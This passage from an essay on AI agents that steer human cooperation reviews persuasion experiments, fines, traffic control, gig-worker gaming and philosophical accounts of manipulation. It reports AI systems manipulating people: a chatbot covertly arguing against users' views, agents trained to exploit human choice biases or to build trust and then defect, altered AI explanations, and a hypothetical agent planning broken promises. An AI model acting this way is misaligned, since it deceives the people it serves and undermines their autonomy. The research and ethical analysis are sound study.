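The first experiment also let people donate part of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and they gave eight pence more after talking with the AI. This is much less than the 21.3 pence for Save the Children, but here the AI was trying to get a signature, not a donation. Another task asked people to click a screen up to 100 times to raise money. Those who had talked with the AI made 2.3 more clicks, but the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition.

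How much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly correlated with how many signatures it got (0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few versions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature, raising the rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

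A possible explanation from exploratory results is that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures rose mainly among people who already had. An agent that talks people into acting may therefore work much like a reminder, by mobilising those who are already willing. Conditional cooperators who expect others to give are plausible targets, but free riders are not unless the agent can show them that cooperating is in their interest.

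Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI in their opinion experiments outperformed elite debaters largely because it wrote faster. It sent replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell which claims were false. An agent built with good intentions could therefore be just as persuasive when its facts are wrong as when they are right.

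Changes in opinion also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's average effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation on a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people talk about whatever they liked. They built a chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for eight weeks. One group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single conversation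 in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift in opinion (standard deviations)** | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| **Shift in a hypothetical vote** | 1 point | 21 points |
| **Typical amount said about basic income** | 54 words per relevant conversation | 212 words |
| **Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations)** | 0.13 | 1.55 |

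The 95% interval for the covert effect on the vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could easily be zero. One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it connects to everyday questions about work and money, so a narrower subject would probably come up even less.

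Velez and colleagues estimate that a covert argument shifted the people who received one by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, so the rarity of these arguments only partly explains their small overall effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities to persuade them were no more persuaded than others. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

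Timing may account for part of the gap. The researchers measured opinions straight after the open conversation, but often long after the covert remarks. The covert effect was about 0.10 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert remark in the last 24 hours, although these people weren't a random selection. The 21 points would probably have shrunk after a few months, as the opinion changes in the debating experiments did.

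People in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as the others during the study. An agent that argues covertly for cooperation would therefore risk some of its users' goodwill for very little influence. Open argument works far better, but people have to sit through it. The assistant in the flood game didn't have this problem because the experiment put a chat before every final decision.

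### Shared statements and arbitrary rules

A language model can also help a group work out what it agrees on. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one to mediate between people with different political views. Members of a small group wrote down their opinions, and the model drafted a statement meant to win wide support, then revised it in response to their criticism. People preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

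Players can endorse a statement without giving any tokens, so a free rider in the pot game could approve "everyone should give 20 tokens" and then give nothing. A shared statement would be more useful in the flood game, where it could set each player's contribution at exactly six tokens. If the players expected one another to follow it, even selfish players would have a reason to comply.

An agent might also simply announce a rule. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people would follow a costly and pointless one. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 coins, worth ten cents each, disappear at one per second. They could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one.

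Some participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and others read that another participant had. Nearly equal shares followed it, 64.3% when ChatGPT had chosen it and 63.9% when a person had, though the researchers had expected people to obey the human more often. Participants had to identify the rule's author before they could begin, so they hadn't missed who chose it. They felt less close to ChatGPT than to other participants.

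Earlier sections showed that people often treat machines worse than humans in games, but in those games the machine or its owner loses something. Here no one gained from obedience, so people had no partner to exploit. Many may also have obeyed because they were told in an experiment that "there is a rule", regardless of who had chosen it. Obeying also cost less than it seems, because the researchers paid each participant for only one of four tasks, picked at random. If each task was equally likely to be picked, the expected cost of obeying was 30 cents.

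People were more willing to follow the rule if they thought that others followed it or disapproved of breaking it, which is how conditional cooperators behave. Suri and colleagues cite earlier work by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, in which people who followed a similar rule went on to cooperate more in public goods games. An agent could probably get such people to cooperate by announcing a sensible rule and showing that others keep it. About a third of people broke the rule even at these stakes, and a social dilemma would give them the same reason to break an agent's rule.

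### Learning how to push people

An agent can also learn from data how to influence people without using words. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained agents on behavioural clones, as was done with the planners in the previous section, but gave most of them hostile aims. In the simplest task, a person repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw a happy face, worth a cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make the person prefer one of the squares, but it had to make each square pay exactly 25 times, so it couldn't just make that one pay more often.

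The agent exploited the fact that people see only the result of the square they choose. It rewarded the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. After training on simulated clones of 484 people, it got 157 new people to choose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the clones. Training on human data mattered, as an agent trained against a standard learning algorithm got the clones to choose the target only 58% of the time.

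In a second task, people had to press a key for one kind of symbol but not for another. An agent raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials by reordering the symbols. These are modest results from very small networks, with ten units or fewer in each clone, and we can infer little from them about the limits of current systems. Researchers have since applied a related method to AI advice. They modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people toward chosen decisions. This worked for both harmful and benign aims, and people often noticed nothing wrong.

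Dezfouli and colleagues' third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any number of them with the agent. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the agent chose how much to return. If the person invested everything and the agent returned half, each ended the round with 30. The researchers trained one agent to earn as much as possible for itself and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

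Both agents influenced people as intended. The selfish agent repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an agent that repaid at random. The fair agent repaid more, people invested more as the game went on, and the gap in earnings was smaller than with the selfish or random agent.

Equal earnings can still be low. If a person invests five units and the agent keeps the resulting 15, each has 15, which meets the fair agent's objective as fully as 30 each would. If the person invests less than five, the agent can't equalise earnings in that round, because the person has already kept more than the agent receives. The agent therefore had a reason to encourage investments of up to five units, but not larger ones. An agent designed to increase welfare would also need total earnings in its objective.

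When investments were low, both agents began with large repayments to build trust, so people couldn't have told from the first few rounds which one they were dealing with.

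## Evidence from fines, traffic and work platforms

People who played the ten-round trust game had little time to work out what the agent was doing. Outside the laboratory, people live with a rule or a machine for months or years, and they can change their behaviour as they learn what they can get away with. In one well-known study, parents took several weeks to adjust fully to a fine for lateness, and by then they were late about twice as often as before the fine.

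### A fine that made parents later

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents came late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of ten shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later the centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason. The table shows average late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the study's weekly counts.

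| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Assuming every child attended five days a week, late collections at the six centres that introduced a fine rose from about 5% to 11% of the total. But in the first week of the fine, those centres averaged 6.5 late collections, against 6.8 at the other four, so a one-week trial would have shown no harm.

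Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with only ten centres. Lateness rose more at each of the six centres with the fine than at any of the four without it. If the fine had no effect, a random choice of six centres would produce that pattern once in 210 times.

The popular explanation is crowding out, in which a payment or penalty weakens a person's own motive to cooperate. Parents may have seen the teacher's wait as a favour that they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The service was cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini must also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity once they have been able to buy it. They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

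Another of their explanations works even if every parent is selfish. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they came late too often. Suppose that coming late is worth 15 shekels to a parent, who sees a 1% chance that the centre will expel the child, at a cost to the parent of 2,000 shekels. The expected cost is 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. When a notice announces the ten-shekel fine, the parent concludes that this is the worst the manager will do, and starts coming late because the fine is less than 15 shekels. After the fine is removed, the parent expects no penalty at all and keeps coming late. This explains parents' behaviour before, during and after the fine without assuming any change in conscience.

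Lateness may also have encouraged more lateness. A parent who is the only one late keeps a teacher from going home, but when five parents are late, each adds little to the wait. So once lateness is common, each parent has little reason to be the first to stop.

Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data don't show whether the explanation based on information or the one based on norms is right. If the fine crowded out goodwill, a welfare-weighing agent should worry about how a fine would affect considerate people. If the fine revealed that the manager was mild, the agent should worry more about selfish people, because anyone who knows that the agent cares about them already suspects that it won't punish them severely, and a small penalty would confirm that suspicion.

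### How far to trust the result

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the study hard to believe. Econlib quotes his complaint that nobody had tried to control the accuracy of the research assistants' records, and that he was not allowed to talk with the teachers. Nick Brown, whose doubts appear in *freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), adds that the researchers promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the staff but then lost the list of names. Brown also objects that the number of children never changed in 20 weeks. This objection is weaker because the paper gives one enrolment figure for each centre.

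Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment, again in ten centres with four as controls, and this time the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports that lateness again rose under a ten-shekel fine, and rose further once the fine ended. Records for each family showed that the increase was larger among families who had often been late before the fine. So the fine seems to have mattered most to people who already had some use for extra time. This supports the original finding, but it comes from the same team, in a short draft that no journal seems to have published.

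A reader's comment under Brown's remarks describes an online survey in which others tried to test the idea. Respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late, but they would go back to their old habits when it ended. However, people imagining a fine may not know how they would behave after two months of paying one, and respondents who answer surveys for money may be unusually sensitive to prices.

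Fining parents who collected their children late seems to have worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which introduced the fine at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late collections fell by about 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Only 11 centres had usable records for 2012. Late collections at those centres between January and May fell from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013, though they rose at three of the centres.

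The two fines differed in almost every respect. The French one charged between €1 and €10 for every 15 minutes a parent was late, depending on family income. Two parents on the minimum wage would owe €12 for an hour, more than either earned in an hour. Families who were late repeatedly could also lose their place, and the town kept the exact conditions vague so that parents couldn't assume a fine was the worst that could happen. A working group that included parents had spent a year designing the scheme, and the town justified it by the staff's right to go home. Deschamps and Pénin think all of this helped. They can't tell from their data which part mattered, and they had no comparison group, so something else that changed between the two years may explain the result.

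Parents may also have adapted. The average delay among late parents was shorter in January 2013 than in 2012, but it then grew steadily, and by May it was longer than the 2012 average.

### When incentives strengthen people's motives

*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often crowd out people's social motives and, less often, strengthen them. The paper describes four ways this can happen. An incentive can reveal what the person offering it wants or believes, suggest that the situation is a market where selfishness is normal, make people feel controlled, or change the preferences they develop over time.

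One example shows how early the feeling of control may matter. Children under two readily helped an adult reach an object, but their rate of helping fell by 40% after they had received a toy for it. In another example, about anger, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, and firefighters responded by calling in sick far more often over Christmas and New Year. The commissioner then cancelled their holiday bonuses. The following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Price can't explain the increase, because the new rules made sick days more expensive.

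Some crowding out happens whatever the size of the incentive, which makes small payments risky. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player gains 7 by defecting on a cooperative partner. Someone whose own motive to cooperate is worth 8 will cooperate unpaid. If any payment destroys that motive, an offer of 3 makes this person defect, and the payer must offer more than 7 to restore cooperation that used to be free. A strictly self-interested person has no such motive to lose and defects with or without the offer of 3.

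Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar pattern when they paid students to take a 50-question intelligence test. Students who earned an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than students offered nothing extra.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found that incentives can strengthen social motives when players in a public goods game spend their own money to fine free riders. Conditional cooperators learn from such a fine that others care enough about the norm to defend it. They may not draw the same conclusion from an artificial agent's fines, because the agent is not a fellow player and may give up nothing to impose them. The agent might do better to let the group decide on the penalties, as Asnières partly did.

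### Smoothing traffic without persuading anyone

An agent can sometimes influence people by changing the conditions they react to, without having to address their motives. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues tested whether a single autonomous car could remove such a wave. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around and told drivers to follow the car ahead without passing it and to catch up if a gap opened.

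Waves formed within three minutes. One car then stopped speeding up to close the gap ahead and aimed for the average speed of the traffic, which takes it just as far with less braking. In the first run, software controlled the car's speed and an observer supplied the target. In the second, a trained human driver controlled the speed. In the third, the software estimated the average speed itself.

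| Who controlled the car's speed | Fuel use, all cars | Hard braking, all cars | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software with a target from an observer** | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| **Trained human driver** | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| **Software alone** | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

These figures compare the wave with the best period under control, so they show the controller at its best. In the first run, fuel use under control ranged from 14.1 to 18.0 litres per 100 km depending on the target speed, compared with 24.6 with the wave. The wave came back when the researchers raised the target from 7.5 to 8 metres per second, slightly faster than the traffic could go. It disappeared when they lowered the target and returned when the driver took over the speed again. The researchers didn't assign conditions at random, but the effect appeared and disappeared with the controller,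 so it is hard to attribute to anything else.

The other drivers had the same instruction to close gaps throughout, and the steady car gave them fewer gaps to close. They benefited without changing their aims or becoming more patient or considerate, and the benefit ended when the control stopped. The human driver also succeeded, which shows that the method doesn't depend on artificial intelligence.

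The experiment also gave drivers no chance to take advantage of the steady car. On an ordinary motorway, a selfish driver can move into the gap in front of it. Stern and colleagues warn that large gaps may cause extra lane changes, which can set off new waves. A controller for a real road therefore has to absorb the waves without leaving large gaps.

In the largest test on a real road, researchers drove 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville in 2022. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes a fleet running several control algorithms. Some of these algorithms had learned by trial and error, as Jang, Lee and Bayen explain in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024). In one part of the test, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues found that a single controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed (*Traffic smoothing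 using explicit local controllers*, 2023). *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars.

That is close to what simulation had suggested. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), automating 4% of cars saved over 15% of fuel in traffic with many waves. But the simulation replayed recorded trips in a single lane, so no one could cut in. On the road, people could, which makes the savings harder to interpret. Drivers who stay behind a steady car may be calmer than those who overtake it, and would use less fuel anyway. Switching the controllers on and off at random times would help separate this effect from the effect of the controllers.

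### Taking advantage of a cautious car

Pedestrians who step in front of a human driver risk meeting one who is distracted, drunk or stubborn. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball pointed out in 2018 that cautious automated cars would remove most of this risk, so pedestrians could cross when they liked and traffic in busy areas would slow down. This is a version of chicken, one of the games in which people cooperated less with a program than with a person.

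In San Francisco, where driverless taxis have run for several years, people have used this caution to stop the cars. In 2023, activists disabled taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They were protesting against the cars rather than exploiting them to get through traffic faster. In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo taxi and asked the woman inside for her phone number. They could do this because the car would not push past them, and the passenger suffered as a result.

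Incidents like these show that people can exploit the cars, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require comparing how pedestrians and drivers act towards automated and ordinary cars that look alike at the same junctions. Repeating the comparison with cars that look different would show whether people respond to the car's behaviour or to knowing that it is a machine.

The operator can't copy tit for tat, because a car designed to protect pedestrians can't credibly threaten to hit one. But the operator can make the car edge forward, take its turn at a junction, or record people who block it. Waymo said in 2025 that it had made its taxis more assertive to cope with busy streets. Other drivers gain less by cutting in front of a more assertive car, but the car also leaves less margin for a pedestrian who makes an honest mistake.

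### Drivers who learn the algorithm

Workers have more time than pedestrians to study an automated system, and more money at stake. Ride-hailing platforms raise fares when drivers are scarce, which should attract more of them. The researchers Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson reported in 2017 that Uber drivers in London and New York had arranged to log off together to raise fares. In 2019 the television station WJLA showed drivers doing the same at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. They switched off their apps shortly before flights landed, waited for fares to rise, and logged back in.

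Drivers can earn more by logging off together. Suppose 60 drivers are waiting for 50 passengers at a fare of $20. The drivers would earn $1,000 between them. If they all log off until the fare reaches $32 and ten passengers give up, the other 40 pay $1,280. The drivers gain $280, while those 40 passengers pay $12 more each and ten people have to find another way home.

The drivers have to solve a social dilemma of their own to do this. Anyone who logs in slightly early is sure of a passenger at the higher fare, while the rest compete for those who are left. Laboratory groups often fail at such games, but the airport drivers could talk, see one another and meet again the next night, all of which favour cooperation. Their cooperation harmed everyone outside the group, but an agent that measured only the drivers' welfare would count it as a success.

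People use similar tricks on systems that allocate work. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago had hung phones in trees close to the collection points. The software appeared to favour the nearest phone, and jobs went quickly, so a phone in a tree could get an order for a driver parked farther away. Drivers who only waited nearby lost work to those who did this.

### Why rewarded measures go wrong

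Each of these systems relied on a measure that had been accurate while nobody had a reason to distort it. A low count of drivers online usually meant a real shortage, and the nearest phone was usually the nearest driver's. Once money depended on the measure, people learned to change it without changing what it measured. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Larger rewards don't solve the problem. Suppose an agent pays people for each act of help it records. Real help takes effort that a person values at 5, and faking it takes effort valued at 2. Without payment, only people who care about others help, so the record is accurate. At a payment of 3, selfish people start faking. At 6, real help nets them 1 and faking nets them 4, so they still fake. The recorded total rises with the payment, so the agent seems to be succeeding.

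The agent can fix this by checking. If it catches a share *q* of the fakes and refuses to pay for them, then for any payment *p* above 5, a selfish person prefers to help when

*q* > 3/*p*

At a payment of 6 the agent has to catch more than half of the fakes, and at 10 more than 30%. So larger payments help once there are checks, because a faker who is caught loses more. But checks take resources. Asnières installed radio-controlled clocks at its centres to limit arguments with parents, and required whoever collected a late child to sign a register.

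Adding a fine or payment also changes who keeps the records and why. Before the fine, directors in Asnières often recorded lateness haphazardly, and some had thrown the records away. Once the fine began, each entry led to a bill. Deschamps and Pénin note that directors may have underreported cases in 2012, in which case the true fall was larger than 40%. But staff who felt sorry for a parent could have left a case out after the fine began, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

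Planners that did well in the laboratory could face the same problem. For example, rewarding people for returning units to a common pool works in the laboratory partly because the software tracks every unit. In a real fishery, an agent would have to rely on reported catches, and fishers would soon learn which reports it rewarded.

### What field cases can and can't settle

The stories about drivers and taxis reached the public because they were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how common gaming is. They could overstate it, because reporters ignore the many drivers who follow the rules, or understate it, because the most successful tricks may be the ones nobody has noticed. A documented case can still show that a weakness exists and that ordinary people can find it, which an experiment with inexperienced players may miss.

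Findings from the field and the laboratory agree most closely on how people treat a cooperative machine that doesn't retaliate. In games, people took more from cooperative programs than from other people, and the men who stopped the taxi relied on the same certainty that the machine would not respond. The findings agree less on how influence holds up over time. Koster and colleagues' planner still raised earnings in a third game, but its players had spent hours at most with it and couldn't talk to one another. The parents in Haifa had weeks, and the drivers at the airport had time and could talk to one another.

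Companies and governments could get both long-term evidence and a fair comparison by introducing an agent in randomly chosen districts first, much as the Haifa researchers did with their six centres. They would have to watch for tricks spreading between districts, because drivers who learned one under the new system could describe it online within hours, and workers in the comparison districts might try it on the old system.

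## When steering people for their own good is manipulation

Even if a trial like that showed that an agent raised cooperation and nobody gamed it, people could still object to the agent's methods. A flood-game player who learned that the assistant was instructed to use subtle guilt might call this manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so they might disagree about whether the player was right. They usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), but not every kind of influence between those two seems to count as manipulation.

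### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. A persuader openly offers arguments or incentives, and a coercer removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases the person knows what is going on. A manipulator influences the person without their awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness in how people decide.

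Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence can be manipulation even when it is kind. Suppose you love martinis but worry about your weight, and you agree that you shouldn't drink tonight. Your friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you stay sober. You did what you thought best, but on this view your friends still manipulated you, because you were carrying out their plan without knowing it. By the same reasoning, an agent that quietly steers people toward cooperation is manipulating them too.

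The usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. She can see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues had already considered such cases, arguing that he coerced her if she couldn't resist, and that otherwise she simply acted on a bad reason. Klenk also objects that, on their view, a trick would stop being manipulation once the target saw through it, though the trickster had done nothing different. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they also criticise "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

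Another account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Someone manipulates people by trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals, as the influencer sees them. On this account, describing a famine vividly so that someone feels as sad as you think the facts deserve is not manipulation.

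This account is generous, perhaps too generous, to a well-meaning agent. It implies that neither the friends who posted the articles nor a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this about the racist, but adds that such a person may be doing something worse. Nagging and peer pressure are also hard for the account to explain, because they don't seem to give the target any faulty belief, desire or emotion. In a newer 2025 version, Noggle tries to cover them by counting it as a mistake when people give in against their own better judgement.

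An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers little beyond hypnosis and the powerful subliminal advertising depicted in films. It excludes even ordinary lies, because the victim still reasons, but from false information. If the idea is broadened to include any influence that isn't rational, it covers too much. Dressing up for a job interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what you are like on other days, yet few people would call it manipulation.

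Klenk himself defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants you to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows you reasons to do it, though they may still care whether you have such reasons. On this account, an official who chooses a default because it works is manipulating people, even if the result is good for them. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't use the word as a criticism. But his definition also seems to cover the well-dressed job applicant. Under the same definition, your friends didn't manipulate you if they chose those articles because the articles addressed a worry you already had.

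### The accounts applied to four kinds of steering

The table applies these accounts to four things an agent might do, using the loose version of bypassing reason.

| | Hidden influence | Trickery | Bypassing reason | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open payment** | No | No | No | If the agent would use anything that worked |
| **Recommended change of partner** | If people misunderstand its purpose | If the agent relies on that misunderstanding | If people just copy their new neighbours | If the agent would use anything that worked |
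| **Default** | If people can't tell why it is there | If the agent thinks the person has more reason to change it | If it works through inattention | Usually |
| **Promises the agent plans to break** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An open payment is the easiest kind of influence to defend. Susser and colleagues treat incentives as a form of persuasion, and Noggle distinguishes changing people's circumstances from manipulating them. Only Klenk's account raises a doubt, because it depends on why the agent chose to pay. A planner that learned by trial and error to maximise earnings would have used any method that raised them. On Klenk's account, the same offer of 7 could be manipulation if it came from that planner, but not if it came from an agent that chose payment because it gives people a real reason to cooperate.

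The encyclopedia lists several ways to treat an algorithm that has no intentions of its own, such as calling its influence "manipulation-like" or blaming a designer who took too little care. Blaming the designer seems the most practical, because the designer chose the algorithm's goal and can answer for it.

A recommended change of partner is harder to judge. Players in McKee and colleagues' network game could refuse any recommendation, but a suggestion to link with somebody looks like advice about who is worth dealing with, and this planner sometimes had another purpose. When it recommended that a cooperator link to a defector, the cooperator would pay five cents a round and get nothing back until the defector started cooperating. A cooperator who understands this can accept the link as a favour to the group. But if the cooperator thinks the recommendation is meant to increase their own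 earnings, the influence is hidden, and if the planner relies on that mistake, it is also using trickery.

A planner that only rearranges people's surroundings may still be manipulating them. The philosopher Joel Rudinow described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him but must admit him under hospital rules. The man seems to have manipulated both of them, though he changed only the officer's beliefs. Susser and colleagues also doubt that there is a clear line between manipulating people and manipulating their situations, since people often manipulate a situation in order to manipulate someone in it.

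A default can affect people differently. If the pot-game form is already filled in at 20 tokens, a conditional cooperator who leaves it there may be doing what he or she wanted anyway, while a selfish player who overlooks it loses 12 tokens. On Noggle's account, an agent that sincerely thinks everyone ought to give hasn't manipulated either of them, but it has manipulated the selfish player if it thinks that player has more reason to keep the tokens and wants them for the group anyway.

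The last case comes from the experiment in China, where an agent that occasionally broke its promises drew more cooperation than one that always kept them. The experiment didn't show that breaking promises was the cause, but suppose a designer concludes that it was and builds an agent that plans to break one promise in five. Each promise the agent plans to break is a lie, and in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a partner who believes it and cooperates gets 0 instead of 30. If every round brings a new partner, any extra cooperation benefits other people, so the designer can't defend the lie as being for that partner's own good.

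The agent could warn everyone that it keeps only four promises in five. Its promises would then be like bluffs in a card game, where players accept some trickery. Nobody has tested whether the agent would still increase cooperation after giving this warning.

Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Most philosophers think that other considerations can outweigh the wrong, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Barnhill suggests that in practical cases, finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem is often more useful. That approach works well here, because a designer can remove the lie from the false promise, or the drawback that someone may not know about from the partner recommendation, without first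 defining manipulation.

### The case for steering

Defenders of nudges often point out that something always shapes people's choices. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and whoever designs the form for contributing to the pot has to set the starting amount at zero or 20, or leave it blank. If influence is unavoidable, they argue, it might as well be helpful.

A good reply in the encyclopedia is that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch similarly argued in 2010, in a passage quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, that deliberately shaping a choice imposes one agent's will on another, even if chance would have influenced the choice just as strongly. So although a form's designer has to pick some starting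 number, that doesn't excuse picking one to exploit people who don't read forms.

A better argument is that social dilemmas harm the people in them. The usual justification for a nudge is that it makes people better off "as judged by themselves", a test that Sunstein (2024) defends. He notes that other nudges aim to reduce harm to others, such as automatic enrolment in green energy. Steering people in a social dilemma partly serves both aims. If an agent gets all four players to put everything in the pot, each ends with 32 tokens instead of 20 and no longer imposes a cost on the other three.

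That defence covers steering the whole group, but not steering a lone free rider, who would drop from 44 tokens to 32 by cooperating. An agent that told this player "it's for your own good" would be wrong, and if it knew the payoffs, it would be lying. It could honestly say that the player was taking advantage of the others, but that moral argument may not persuade someone selfish.

Defenders can also argue that people would endorse the influence if they understood it. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, and points to courtship, which often involves a good deal of it. If someone has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, a friend who uses a little manipulation to prevent this may be supporting that person's own decision. A group that has agreed to protect a fishery might welcome similar help when its members are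 tempted to cheat.

People's endorsement is good evidence only if the steering didn't produce it. People who have cooperated for a year under an agent may approve because they have seen the benefits, or because they have got used to it and forgotten the alternatives. Sunstein suggests that in some hard cases we may need to ask directly what is good for people, or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. An agent could test active choice by occasionally giving people a full explanation and a blank form, and seeing how much they give.

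### The case against steering

The oldest objection is that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing", as Hausman and Welch put it (quoted in Gingerich (2015), *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). Buss replies that manipulation doesn't take a choice away, since the manipulator relies on the target to make it. But people may resent being relied on in this way. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a nudge can be worrying even when it is compatible with reasoning well, because a designer can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designer's ends. The flood-game assistant's appeal to players' own earnings was often sound. But the assistant chose that appeal because it suited their type, and it still aimed for higher contributions even when a player had more reason to give less.

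The objection about power applies especially to artificial agents. Yeung's *‘Hypernudge’* (2017) contrasts a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. Neither forces drivers to do anything, but the hump is the same for everyone and doesn't change, while the app tracks each driver and adjusts its advice when the driver ignores it. Yeung calls this personalised, constantly updated influence a hypernudge. Unlike an ordinary nudge, it can use a person's resistance as information for the next attempt. One company can apply it to millions of people at once, and the company knows far more about them than they know about the company.

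Power of this kind is also hard to check. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* sets out the objection that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes and bans, so citizens find it harder to control them. In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) writes that he and Cosma Shalizi object to nudging because it lacks feedback, not because it is coercive. People who gave 20 tokens because that was the number on a form may never find out that they had anything to complain about, whereas people who think their tax bill is unfair know whom to complain to.

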